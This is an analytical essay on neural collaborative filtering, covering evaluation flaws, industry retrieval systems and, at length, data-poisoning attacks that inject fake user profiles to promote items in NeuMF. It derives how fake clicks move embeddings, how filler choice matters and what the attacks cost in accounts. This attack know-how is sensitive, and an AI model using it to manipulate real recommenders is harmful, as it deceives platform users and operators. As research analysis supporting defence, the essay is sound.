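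The experiment differs somewhat from a real recommender. Its embeddings are fixed, whereas NCF trains them together with the network, and people's real tastes need not follow a dot product. NeuMF also has multiplication built into its GMF half, so the result helps explain the poor performance of the MLP alone more than that of NeuMF.

### The problem with 100 random items

All the hit ratios above come from ranking one hidden item among 100 random ones. Krichene and Rendle write in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* that this shortcut can put recommenders in the wrong order, and they cite the NCF paper as an example of its use.

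In their illustration, five users choose from 10,000 items. Recommender A ranks each user's hidden item 100th. Recommender C ranks one of them 2nd and the other four 212th or lower. In top-ten lists from the full catalogue, C gets one hit out of five and A gets none. But when each hidden item is ranked against only 99 random items, A gets a hit every time and C only 57% of the time. An item in 100th place has 1% of the catalogue ahead of it, so on average about one of the 99 random items outranks it.

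The same thing happens on MovieLens. A film ranked 300th out of 3,706 has about 8% of the others ahead of it, so it will usually make the top 10 of 101. A film can therefore count as a hit by ranking in roughly the top tenth of the catalogue, even if it ranks too low for users to ever see it. When Krichene and Rendle applied the NCF test to real recommenders on MovieLens data, the recommender that did worst on full rankings scored best.

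Researchers have proposed ways to keep using sampled evaluation. Krichene and Rendle themselves suggest scaling an item's rank in the sample up to the full catalogue, which often recovers the right order but makes the results noisier. On MovieLens, second place among 101 scales up to about 38th, and the sample gives little information about the places in between. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this problem with short lists a "blind spot" and develop better estimates. Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray (2022), in *Don't recommend the obvious*, defend sampling popular items instead, because it measures whether a system can tell what is special to a user from what everybody likes.

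The criticism applies to the retest as much as to the original. Rendle and colleagues showed that NeuMF does not beat MF on the test its inventors chose. That undermines the 2017 claim but does not establish which model fills a real top 10 better. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence on that in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*. They ranked every film in the smaller MovieLens-100K, and MF beat a model with one hidden layer on all their ranking measures. Their theory also favours MF when the set of users and items is fixed, because its guaranteed limit on errors tightens faster as data accumulates. It favours NCF for a continuing stream of new interactions, because MF's limit loosens as the numbers of users and items grow. These are worst-case guarantees, so they suggest where each model might do well but do not predict its score on a particular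 data set.

### The cost of scoring every item

The case against the MLP was about speed as well as accuracy. A large service has to pick from millions of items within a few milliseconds of a request. With embeddings of 128 numbers, a dot product takes 128 multiplications per item. An MLP of the middle width that Rendle and colleagues tested takes about 295,000 per item, or 295 billion for a catalogue of a million items.

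Even the dot product is too slow to compute for every item. But the items with the highest dot products have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction as the user's, or are unusually long, so the service can index the items in advance and search only a small part of the catalogue. This is called approximate nearest-neighbour search, and in 2020 Rendle and colleagues knew of no equivalent for MLPs.

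Engineers have since found ways to search large catalogues using a neural similarity measure. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search under Neural Similarity Metric for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2022) describes a method that links similar items in a graph, then moves step by step to neighbours that the neural network scores more highly. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses this method throughout its display advertising.

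Ding and Zhai (2024), in *Retrieval with Learned Similarities*, use a formula that is easier to search. It gives each user and each item several short embeddings, takes the dot products of the pairs, and adds them up with weights that depend on both the user and the item. They prove that such a mixture can approximate any scoring function, although, as with the MLP, this does not guarantee that training will find that approximation. For speed, they first use plain dot products to collect a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, then apply the full formula only to those.

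Ding and Zhai's search was up to 66 times faster on a question-answering task while still finding over 99% of the right items. On their largest recommendation set, with 674,044 books, the methods that reached this accuracy for lists of 100 were about five times faster than scoring everything. The learned formula also gave better recommendations than the standard one, raising hit ratios for the top 10 by 16% on average across six comparisons. Ding and Zhai agree with Rendle and colleagues that learned formulas often fail to beat dot products, but show that a well-designed one can.

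LinkedIn's engineers came to a similar view. *LiNR* (2024), which describes the company's retrieval system, cites the finding that a plain MLP does worse than a tuned dot product. Once tuned, an MLP that took the position-by-position product of the embeddings as input, as in GMF, was reliably better than a dot product. The mixture formula also brought a significant improvement in production. However, *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (2026), which extends the LinkedIn system, reports that industrial retrieval typically uses a dot product or cosine similarity.

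### What large platforms run in 2026

Large services now usually split recommendation into two stages. Retrieval cuts a huge catalogue down to a small set of candidates, and ranking then scores those candidates with a slower, more detailed model. The social network X published code for its main feed that works this way. It ranks posts with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, adapted from its sister company's Grok (X, 2026). A copy of the documentation hosted by Polymech shows a "two-tower" model at the retrieval stage. One network computes an embedding for the user, another computes one for the item, and a simple formula combines the two only at the end.

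The MLPerf benchmarks have moved away from NCF, as industry had before them. The June 2026 training results in NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) still include the ranking model DLRM-dcnv2, which combines 26 embedding tables with numerical inputs. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has introduced DLRMv3 for the separate tests of how fast systems can serve a trained model. DLRMv3 takes a history of around 7,000 of the user's past actions as input. Attention layers, which learn how much each action should count, process this history, and an MLP then predicts the probability of a click, a like or a viewing.

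DLRMv3 has one main embedding table, with 512 numbers for each of a billion items. The table takes up a terabyte, 20 times as much as the previous version's tables, and the model does 6,500 times as much computation per candidate as that version. MLCommons chose the design to resemble current production systems, but had to invent the data because no public dataset was large enough.

Generative recommenders, a newer approach, give each item a short code called a semantic ID. They produce the codes of recommended items, much as a language model produces words, instead of scoring the catalogue. NVIDIA already supplies example software for training and running them.

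Several parts of NCF survive in these systems. Ranking models still look up learned embeddings, often pass them through an MLP at the end, and predict the probability of an action from records of past behaviour. NCF's most famous idea, using an MLP in place of the dot product to search a whole catalogue, has fared worst. Fixed user embeddings are also becoming less common, since sequence models can work out what a user wants from the history itself.

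### Carrying attack results over from NeuMF

An attack on NeuMF adds fake user behaviour to change the embeddings the model learns. Deployed systems also learn from user behaviour, so they plausibly share this weakness, but the measured success rates do not carry over because these systems select items differently. In NeuMF experiments, one model scores every item, and an item needs only a high enough score to enter the top 10. On a two-stage platform, the target item must first get through retrieval and then rank highly in a second stage, which may use information that fake clicks cannot easily alter.

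A fake profile for NeuMF is an unordered set of items, while a sequence model also learns from the order of the items. A sequence model might therefore learn very little from profiles built for NeuMF, although an attacker who controls the order has another way to influence it. Only tests on sequence models can show whether this difference makes manipulation harder or easier.

The retest matters for research on attacks because NeuMF does not represent the most accurate recommenders, even on MovieLens, where a tuned dot product does at least as well. An experiment that attacks only NeuMF cannot show that depth caused the damage, since MF would learn its embeddings from the same fake profiles. The experiment also needs an MF model, tuned with equal care and trained on those profiles.

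## What one fake profile changes inside the model

A fake click affects real users' scores through the target item's embedding, which the model uses to score that item for every user. How far the effect spreads depends on which other parameters the fake and real users share. The effect is easiest to calculate for GMF, the part of NeuMF that computes a weighted dot product and is almost the same as MF. Adding the MLP's hidden layers then shows how depth changes the effect.

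### One fake click in GMF

Suppose a fake user *v* has clicked the target item *t*, and a real user *u* has not. Before applying the sigmoid, GMF computes a raw score for the fake user and the target:

*r*ᵥₜ = Σₖ *h*ₖ *x*ᵥₖ *y*ₜₖ

Here *x*ᵥ is the fake user's embedding, *y*ₜ is the target's, and *k* runs over the positions in the embeddings. The predicted score is *s*ᵥₜ = σ(*r*ᵥₜ). The fake click puts a 1 in the user-item matrix at the cell for *v* and *t*, so the log loss is −log *s*ᵥₜ.

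Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to that number's effect on the loss. A small rise in the raw score lowers the loss by 1 − *s*ᵥₜ times as much, and a small rise in *y*ₜₖ changes the raw score by *h*ₖ*x*ᵥₖ times as much. With a step size of η, the target's embedding therefore changes by

Δ*y*ₜₖ = η (1 − *s*ᵥₜ) *h*ₖ *x*ᵥₖ

The real user's raw score for the target uses the same embedding, so it changes too:

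Δ*r*ᵤₜ = Σₖ *h*ₖ *x*ᵤₖ Δ*y*ₜₖ = η (1 − *s*ᵥₜ) Σₖ *h*ₖ² *x*ᵤₖ *x*ᵥₖ

The squared weights are never negative, so the sum measures how closely the two users' embeddings align. The fake click raises the target's score for real users who resemble the fake user and lowers it for those who don't. The factor 1 − *s*ᵥₜ makes this effect strongest while the model assigns the fake click a low probability and shrinks it as the model learns to predict the click.

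For example, let *h* = (1, 1), *y*ₜ = (0, 0), *x*ᵥ = (0.9, 0.1) and η = 0.1. The raw score is 0 and the predicted score is 0.5, so the target's embedding moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) = (0.045, 0.005).

| Real user's embedding | Calculation | Change in raw score for the target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.005 | +0.046 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 × 0.045 + 1 × 0.005 | −0.0175 |

After the sigmoid, the score for the similar user rises from 0.5 to about 0.511, and the score for the dissimilar user falls to about 0.496. The click doesn't change *h* or the fake user's own embedding in this example, because those updates are proportional to *y*ₜ, which is zero.

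Other training methods lead to much the same rule. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (Cheng, 2026) derives it for models that turn the scores of all items into probabilities adding up to 1. In these models, a click moves the item's embedding towards the user's by the step size times 1 minus the predicted probability. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pull under BPR, the pairwise method. Tang and colleagues found that fake profiles built against dot-product models also worked on a model that scores items by their distance from the user. They took this to suggest that fake users pull target items towards real users.

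### Why the filler items matter

A new account's embedding starts as random numbers. "Neural Collaborative Filtering" drew them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. An embedding this small has almost no effect on the target. In the example above, a fake user at (0.01, 0.01) would move each of the target's numbers by only 0.0005.

Clicks on filler items make the fake user's embedding longer and give it a direction. By the same derivation as before, a click on filler item *i* changes the fake user's embedding by

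Δ*x*ᵥₖ = η (1 − *s*ᵥᵢ) *h*ₖ *y*ᵢₖ

Training moves the fake user's embedding in the same direction as those of real users who chose the same item, so it ends up near them. The fake user's click on the target item then moves that item's embedding towards the real users' embeddings too.

If the fake profile had no filler, only the target would pull the fake user's embedding towards it, which is a problem for the attacker when the target is unpopular. Cheng explains that rare items get few clicks to pull them towards particular users, while zeros from many users push them away from the average user. The fake user's embedding can move towards such an item until the model predicts the fake click correctly, with hardly any real user's score for the target rising.

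The choice of filler also determines which real users the attack reaches. Liu and colleagues trained LightGCN, a graph-based model that also scores by dot product, on MovieLens-1M and found a single direction in the embeddings along which an item's position correlated with its popularity at 0.99. They attribute this to popular items attracting many different people, whose embeddings average out to roughly that of the average user. By this reasoning, popular filler places a fake user near the average user and gives the target a small gain with many people, which fits the early finding that bandwagon attacks work well. Niche filler should give a larger gain with fewer people, as in the horror-film attack.

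Each filler click also pulls that filler item towards the fake user, so the fake profile raises the scores of the target's competitors among the same real users. Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason adding more filler items does not always strengthen an attack.

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that the effect is this selective. They added fake profiles with random or popular filler to check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, and trained MF and LightGCN on the result. Ten times during training, they checked whether a target item was in each real user's top 50. Most users never had one there, and almost none had one at all ten checks. With LightGCN, the attack was more likely to reach the users whose histories the model fitted best. They attribute this to the way a well-fitted user's embedding reflects links through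 shared items. Those links include the false one that runs from the user to a filler item, then to the fake user and on to the target.

### What the MLP adds

The same calculation works for any model trained by gradient descent. The gradient ∇*r* of a raw score is a list with one entry for each number in the model, giving the rate at which the score changes with that number. After one training step on the fake click, the raw score of any user *u* for any item *j* changes by approximately

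Δ*r*ᵤⱼ ≈ η (1 − *s*ᵥₜ) ∇*r*ᵤⱼ · ∇*r*ᵥₜ

The dot product of the two gradients is large when both scores depend strongly, and in the same direction, on the same parameters. In MF, two pairs with different users and different items share no parameters, so a step on one pair leaves the other's score unchanged. In GMF, all pairs share the weights *h*, and in the MLP they share whole layers.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use this approximation to measure how much each training example contributed to a prediction. They tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, about as many as the smallest NeuMF has on MovieLens-1M. The predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.978. The formula assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, but He and colleagues trained the MLP with Adam, so the sizes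 of the changes would differ there.

The MLP half of the earlier miniature NeuMF, which has one hidden layer of two units, shows how the effect spreads. The target film has the embedding (0.4, 0.6) and the fake user has (0.5, 0.2). For this pair, only the first hidden unit is on, with an output of 0.6. The output weight is 0.5, so the raw score is 0.3 and the predicted score is 0.574. The table shows how one fake click with a step size of 0.1 changes the raw scores of a real user at (0.4, 0.1) for the target and for a film at (0.2, 0.2) that no fake user has clicked. Only the first hidden unit is on for this user with either film.

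| Part of the model that changed | Effect on the target's score | Effect on the other film's score |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight | +0.013 | +0.013 |
| Weights and constant of the hidden unit | +0.019 | +0.015 |
| Target film's embedding | +0.013 | 0 |
| Total | +0.045 | +0.028 |

Recalculating both scores with the updated numbers gives +0.046 for the target and +0.029 for the other film, so the approximation is close. The fake click also raised the score of a film it did not involve, which does not help the attacker because the target has to overtake other films to enter a top 10. The target gains only 0.017 on this film, and most of that comes from the target's own embedding.

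Similarity between users also works differently in the MLP. The effect of the target's embedding on a user's score depends on which hidden units are on for that user. If the same units are on for the fake user and a real one, the change in the target's embedding raises both scores equally, however different the users' embeddings are. For a user at (0.2, 0.2), both units are on, and this part of the gain falls from 0.013 to 0.003.

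In a model of realistic size, the shared weights also have many more examples to fit. One pass through MovieLens-1M uses about 5 million examples, counting the sampled zeros, and each one adjusts the output weights. Even 302 fake clicks on the target are only 0.006% of that total.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the view that the target's embedding matters most. They stopped requiring each fake user to click the target and chose items for the random and bandwagon attacks by the usual rules. With an attack size of 5% on MovieLens-100K, the average hit ratio for ten random target films stayed at about 0.0025. The fake profiles still changed the shared weights, but that did not promote the targets.

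### What happens to an obscure film

A film's embedding has far fewer examples to fit. On MovieLens-1M, a film that five people have watched gets roughly 1,100 sampled zeros per pass, so ones make up about 0.5% of its examples. An attack size of 5% adds 302 fake users. If they all click the film, ones make up 307 of its roughly 1,407 examples, or 22%.

| Examples for the film in one pass | Ones | Zeros | Share of ones |
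|---|---|---|---|
| All users, before the attack | 5 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| All users, after the attack | 307 | 1,100 | 22% |
| Real users only, after the attack | 5 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| Fake users only | 302 | 0 | 100% |

The program draws a user's zeros only from items that user has not clicked, so the fake users supply no zeros for the target. The data for real users are the same as before. A model that could tell real and fake users apart perfectly would still predict about 0.005 for real users, while one that could not tell them apart at all would predict about 0.22 for everyone. A trained NeuMF will usually predict a value between these two for real users.

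The zeros counteract the attack more strongly as it succeeds. A zero from a real user changes the target's embedding by −η *s*ᵤₜ *h*ₖ *x*ᵤₖ, which is a tiny step while the predicted score *s*ᵤₜ is 0.005. If the attack raises that score to 0.05, the step becomes about ten times as large. Meanwhile, the fake clicks have less effect as the model learns to predict them. If the fake and real users had identical embeddings, the two effects would balance where 307 × (1 − *s*) = 1,100 × *s*, which again gives a score of 0.22.

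The fake users' embeddings can differ from everyone else's, so the model can fit the fake clicks without raising real users' scores nearly as much. Tang and colleagues plotted the embeddings after an attack with random filler and found that the fake users clustered together. An attacker therefore has to choose filler that keeps the fake users' embeddings close to those of real users.

Even a score of 0.22 would be about average for a film, because a fifth of the training examples are 1s and the rest are 0s. A film of average popularity appears in few top-10 lists. That helps explain why, at this attack size, Huang and colleagues measured a target hit ratio of only 0.0060 for unpopular films, or about 36 of the 6,040 users.

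Some users are also better protected than others, because the number of zeros grows with a user's activity. A user with 1,000 ratings supplies a zero for the target about 1.5 times per pass, while a user with 20 ratings supplies one about every 46 passes. NeuMF does most of its learning in the first ten passes, so many light users may never supply a zero for the target. Their scores for the target then depend on what the model has learned from other people. This might make light users easier to influence, but that is an inference from the sampling rule.

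### From one step to a trained model

The one-step formula leaves out how the rest of the data respond during the remaining training. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect on a model that has finished training. If ℓ is the loss on a single example, giving slightly more weight to the fake click changes the loss on a test example at the rate

−∇ℓ(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(fake click)

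In this formula, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, not the output weights *h*. It measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Many examples constrain a popular film's embedding, so a fake click moves it less than it would move an obscure film's.

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, used this formula to estimate each real user's influence, then designed an attack that adds one fake profile with high predicted influence. They report promising results, so even a single profile may have a measurable effect. But the formula is less reliable for deep models because, as Garima and colleagues point out, it assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of modern networks.

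### Properties that may make a recommender open to manipulation

The table lists seven properties that might help an attacker. "Tested" means experiments have examined the property's role in attacks on recommenders, and "reasoned" means the argument that it helps rests mainly on how the models work.

| Property | How it could help an attacker | Specific to deep models? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
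| Open input | Anyone can add training data by opening accounts | No | Tested |
| Thin data on unpopular items | Fake clicks can outnumber real ones | No | Tested, with mixed results |
| Free embeddings for each identity | A new account's clicks alone determine its embedding | No, MF has them too | Reasoned |
| Shared weights | A fake click changes the scoring formula for everyone | Mostly | Reasoned |
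| Periodic retraining | The model absorbs fake clicks without any break-in | No | Reasoned |
| Trainable surrogates | The attacker can improve fake profiles on a private copy | No | Tested |
| Opacity | The operator cannot easily see why an item has risen | Partly | Reasoned |

The evidence is strongest for open input. In 2004, Lam and Riedl's experiments showed that fake users could manipulate neighbour-based systems. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) presented near-optimal attacks on matrix factorization before NCF existed.

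An item's embedding is easier to move when the item has few interactions, but moving it does not always get the item recommended. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified theory in which an item's initial embedding is an average over all its real and fake raters. If every real user has rated the item, an attack size of 5% gives the fake users about 4.8% of the weight. For the film with five real clicks, fake users supply 98% of the clicks, but the film also starts further from most users' top 10.

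The experiments reflect both effects. Tang and colleagues tried to promote sets of five Gowalla venues on NeuMF and measured the share of users who had at least one of the five in their top 50. For venues from the less popular half of the catalogue, the share rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. For fairly popular venues, just below the top 5%, it rose from 2.9% to 5.8%, which is a smaller relative increase but a larger absolute one. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items are harder to promote because their embeddings are further from those of real users.

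Free embeddings can help or hinder an attack. Only clicks connect a fake account's embedding to those of real people, so an attacker can use filler clicks to place it among any group of users. Because the embeddings are free, the model can also move fake users away from everyone else. A neighbour-based system stores no embeddings, but it compares accounts only by their behaviour, so an attacker can exploit it in a similar way.

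Shared weights are the property most closely tied to depth. They let one click affect every score, but the examples above suggest that much of this effect raises the scores of the target and its competitors together. An attacker could in principle choose filler items that change the shared weights in the target's favor. Only a direct comparison with tuned MF can show whether that makes NeuMF easier to attack.

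A fake profile affects a model that learns in advance only once the model is retrained. Neighbour-based systems that compute predictions directly from the stored ratings can respond to a fake rating at once. Tang and colleagues retrained each victim model once, from scratch, on data that included the fake profiles. Repeated retraining could amplify an attack if real users click the promoted item and those clicks enter the next training run. A service could also undo the attack by deleting the fake accounts and retraining from scratch.

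A surrogate does not have to be a deep model or the same kind of model as the victim. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that fake users designed against a neighbour-based system also worked against NCF and MF. Standard deep learning libraries have made surrogates more convenient by calculating gradients automatically, although Tang and colleagues note that these libraries poorly support some older ways of training MF. Attacks still transfer imperfectly from surrogate to victim, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) aims to improve that transfer.

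A neighbour-based system can list the users behind a recommendation, but neither MF nor NCF can do so directly. Gradient tracing can partly solve this problem for both. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the images in a training set the wrong labels, then ranked all the images by how strongly training on each one influenced the model's prediction for that same image. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

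That test involved image recognition, where a wrong label contradicts the picture. A fake click is harder to identify because it looks like a real choice by an unusual customer. The practical version of the method also uses gradients from only a few saved copies of the model, which may make its estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

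## The 2021 attack designed for NeuMF

Early attacks used hand-written rules to pick a fake profile's filler items. Huang and colleagues instead computed these items specifically for NeuMF, in a paper presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2021. They describe it as the first systematic study of data poisoning against deep recommenders, and it contains the most detailed measurements of how far fake accounts can move an item in NeuMF's rankings.

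### The 2016 attack on matrix factorization

Five years earlier, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* had treated writing fake ratings as a calculus problem. It assumes the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and all the settings. It justifies this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker chooses a quantity to maximise, such as the sum of all real users' predicted ratings for the target item.

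The method starts with random fake ratings and trains the model on the real and fake data together. It then calculates how the attacker's objective would change if each fake rating were slightly higher, adjusts the ratings accordingly, and retrains, repeating until the ratings settle. Calculating this change is difficult because fake ratings affect real users' predictions only through training. It is manageable in MF because, at the end of training, an item's embedding solves a small set of linear equations involving the item's ratings and the embeddings of the users who gave them. If the other embeddings stay fixed, a short formula shows how one fake rating affects the item's embedding. No such formula exists for hidden layers with ReLU, so the method does not carry over directly to NeuMF.

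In the version that Huang and colleagues later used for comparison, the program picks each fake user's items at random and optimizes only the ratings. This matters for their results because NeuMF discards the ratings.

### A problem with another problem inside it

Huang and colleagues aim at the target hit ratio itself. If *F* stands for the fake profiles and *t* for the target item, the attacker wants to

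maximise HR(*t*, *ŵ*(*F*))

where *ŵ*(*F*) is the set of parameters that minimises the training loss on the real data and *F* together, and HR is the target hit ratio of *t* under those parameters. The attacker may add only a fixed number of profiles, each with a fixed maximum of filler items.

This is called a bilevel problem because one optimization contains another. The attacker searches for the best *F*, but evaluating each *F* requires training a whole NeuMF on it, even if only one filler item has changed. Huang and colleagues say that adjusting one profile gradually could take thousands of rounds. At 1,000 rounds each, the 302 profiles of a 5% attack on MovieLens-1M would require 302,000 trainings.

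The attacker cannot try every combination, since there are about 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 30 filler films from the 1,681 available in MovieLens-100K. The attacker also cannot simply follow a gradient, because a profile either includes an item or does not, and the hit ratio stays the same until the target outranks the last item on some user's recommendation list.

To get round the second difficulty, Huang and colleagues replace the hit ratio with a smoother measure. For each real user who has not interacted with the target, they take

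log(score of the item in last place on the list) − log(score of the target)

and add up the results. If the tenth film on a user's list scores 0.60 and the target scores 0.20, the gap is log 3, or 1.10. If the target scores 0.05, the gap is 2.48. Any rise in the target's score now counts as progress, even when it is still far from the list. Once the target has entered a user's list by a set margin, raising it further earns nothing, so the attack concentrates on people it has not yet reached.

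### The poison model

The remaining difficulty is having to retrain the model to see the effect of each change to the data. Huang and colleagues avoid this by building the sort of model a successful attack would create, which they call the poison model, and using it to guess what data would produce such a model. In their main experiments, the poison model has the same structure and settings as the victim model.

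The attacker first gives a new fake user a single interaction, with the target, and trains the poison model normally on the real data and the fake profiles so far. Training then continues with a different loss:

ordinary training loss + λ × attack loss

The attack loss, weighted by λ, is built mainly from the gaps described above. This stage changes the model's parameters directly to push the target up real users' lists, while the ordinary loss keeps the model accurate. Without the ordinary loss, the poison model could recommend the target to everyone and predict everything else badly, and no operator who trains for accuracy would end up with such a model.

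The attacker then uses the poison model to predict the fake user's scores, and the highest-scoring items, apart from the target, become the filler. The reasoning is that training makes a model give high scores to items people have chosen, so the items it scores highly for the fake user are plausible guesses at the choices that would produce such a model. This is a heuristic with no guarantee. Predictions from a model trained on sparse data are also unstable, so each time an item serves as filler, the program lowers that item's chance of being used again. This links the target to a wider range of items.

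Once a profile is finished, the process starts again for the next fake user. On MovieLens-1M, Huang and colleagues produced five profiles at a time, which reduced computation but lost some precision. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* divides injection attacks into those that follow hand-written rules, train a neural network to generate fake behaviour, or follow gradients. The poison model combines the last two approaches, because gradients shape the network and the attacker takes the profile from its predictions.

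### The experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and a Last.fm music data set in which users tag artists. They converted every rating or tag to a 1. In the Last.fm data, they kept only users and artists with at least 10 interactions, which reduced the users from 1,892 to 701 and the artists from 17,632 to 1,594.

For each data set, they drew ten target items at random and ten from the unpopular items, except on MovieLens-1M, where they drew five of each. They counted an item as unpopular if it had fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K, fewer than 10 on MovieLens-1M or fewer than 12 on Last.fm. Because of the earlier filter, even the unpopular artists on Last.fm must have had 10 or 11 listeners.

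Each fake profile had 30 filler items by default. Because a deep recommender's results vary between training runs, Huang and colleagues trained and tested the victim 30 times and averaged the results. The table gives the target hit ratios for lists of ten at an attack size of 5%, when the attacker has all the data and knows the victim's structure and settings. "MF attack" is the 2016 method.

| Data set and targets | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | MF attack | Poison model |
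|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |

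The poison model comes first in every row, and all the attacks work to some degree. These figures apply if the operator removes none of the fake accounts.

### What each real user costs

On MovieLens-1M, the attack raises the number of real users with a randomly chosen target film in their top 10 from about 10 to about 60, out of 6,040. Gaining those roughly 50 users in one set of lists takes 302 fake accounts, or about six per user gained. Each fake profile contains the target and 30 filler items, so the accounts make 9,362 fake interactions, about 190 per user gained.

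The same calculation for the other data sets gives the figures below. The last column compares the target's final hit ratio with that of the average item.

| Data set and targets | Fake accounts | Additional real users | Accounts per additional user | Visibility, average item = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 47 | 12 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 47 | 19 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
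| MovieLens-1M, random | 302 | 50 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 302 | 36 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| Last.fm, random | 35 | 15 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 35 | 11 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

In every case the attacker needs more fake accounts than the number of real people the item gains. But the item's visibility also ends up well above average. On MovieLens-1M, the random targets go from 0.6 to 3.7 times the average film's visibility.

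An above-average item is still recommended far less often than a popular one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* found that ten already popular films on MovieLens-100K appeared, on average, in the top 20 for about 25% of the users who had not yet rated them. The poison model reached only 1.5% to 2% on the same data. The comparison is rough because the 25% figure comes from a neighbour-based system with longer recommendation lists.

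An attacker with only a few fake accounts may gain almost nothing from them. At an attack size of 0.5% on MovieLens-100K, which is about five accounts, a random target gains less than one additional user on average. For unpopular targets, the number of accounts needed per additional user falls from about seven at 0.5% to 2.4 at 5%.

If the MovieLens-1M proportions held on a service with a million users, 50,000 fake accounts would add the promoted item to about 8,200 users' recommendation lists. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of an account and the value of being recommended, which these experiments don't measure. An item that stays on someone's list may be seen many times before the model is next retrained.

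In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) see the number of accounts required as the main reason to doubt that such attacks are practical. They say earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. Their own attack promotes a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend to a chosen group of users, and puts the target in the same fake profiles so that the recommender learns to associate the two. In a test on Amazon book data with a form of MF as the victim, an attack size of 0.1% put the target in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of users. At 0.05%, it did so for 0.38% of users. The figure for the closest rival attack was zero at both sizes.

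This suggests that an attack can succeed with considerably fewer accounts than the 2021 attack needed. But Mao and colleagues measure success within the group they target and did not attack NeuMF in these tests, so their figures do not translate directly into accounts per user. They also point out that an attacker who needs fewer accounts still has to pay to register them and still risks being noticed by the platform.

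### The large multiples

Huang and colleagues often report their results as multiples. For unpopular artists on Last.fm, the hit ratio rises from 0.0003 to 0.0161, an increase of about 53 times the starting value. This means the average unpopular artist is recommended to about 11 of the 701 users, up from about 0.2. The multiple is imprecise because a starting value anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.00035 would round to 0.0003, so the final value could be anywhere from 46 to 64 times the original. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio starts at 0, so there is no multiple.

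Huang and colleagues take the large multiples as a sign that the attack works especially well on unpopular items. They suggest this is because such items are associated with few others and so face less competition as they rise. In absolute terms, though, only the MovieLens-100K results fit this interpretation. On the other two data sets, the random targets gained more users than the unpopular ones.

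The multiples show that an item almost nobody sees can become more visible than the average item, which could matter a lot to someone selling it. But differences in the multiples between data sets mostly reflect how visible the items were before the attack.

### How much of the gain comes from the optimization

On Last.fm, an attacker who picked filler items at random reached a hit ratio of 0.0216 for random targets, against 0.0243 with the poison model, a difference of two people out of 701. On MovieLens-1M, the poison model's advantage over the bandwagon attack was about 11 people out of 6,040. In these two cases, the simple attacks achieved 88% and 77% of the poison model's gain. The poison model made the most difference for unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, where the best of the other attacks achieved only 16% of its gain.

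Results also vary a lot between targets. Among the ten random artists on Last.fm, the standard deviation of the hit ratio was 0.0109 under the poison model's attack and 0.0098 under the random attack, several times the difference between the two attacks' average hit ratios. Every attack used the same ten targets, so comparing the attacks artist by artist would test this difference more precisely, but Huang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

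The result on Last.fm may have been close because the attack spread its filler items much as random selection would. The researchers counted how often each filler item appeared, and no artist on Last.fm appeared more than twice across all the fake profiles. A 5% attack has 35 profiles with 30 filler items each, so 1,050 choices were spread over some 1,600 artists. On MovieLens-100K, where the same film could appear up to 13 times, the poison model could favour particular films more strongly, and it beat random filler by a much wider margin.

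If Huang and colleagues followed the published 2016 method exactly, their MF attack was in effect a random attack, since it optimizes only ratings that NeuMF discards. The MF and random attacks do score similarly for random targets on all three data sets. But the MF attack got weaker when the attacker knew less of the data, which should not happen if it chose items at random. Their version may have differed from the published one, or the change may be noise. Either way, the comparison is poor evidence that attacks built for MF fail against deep models.

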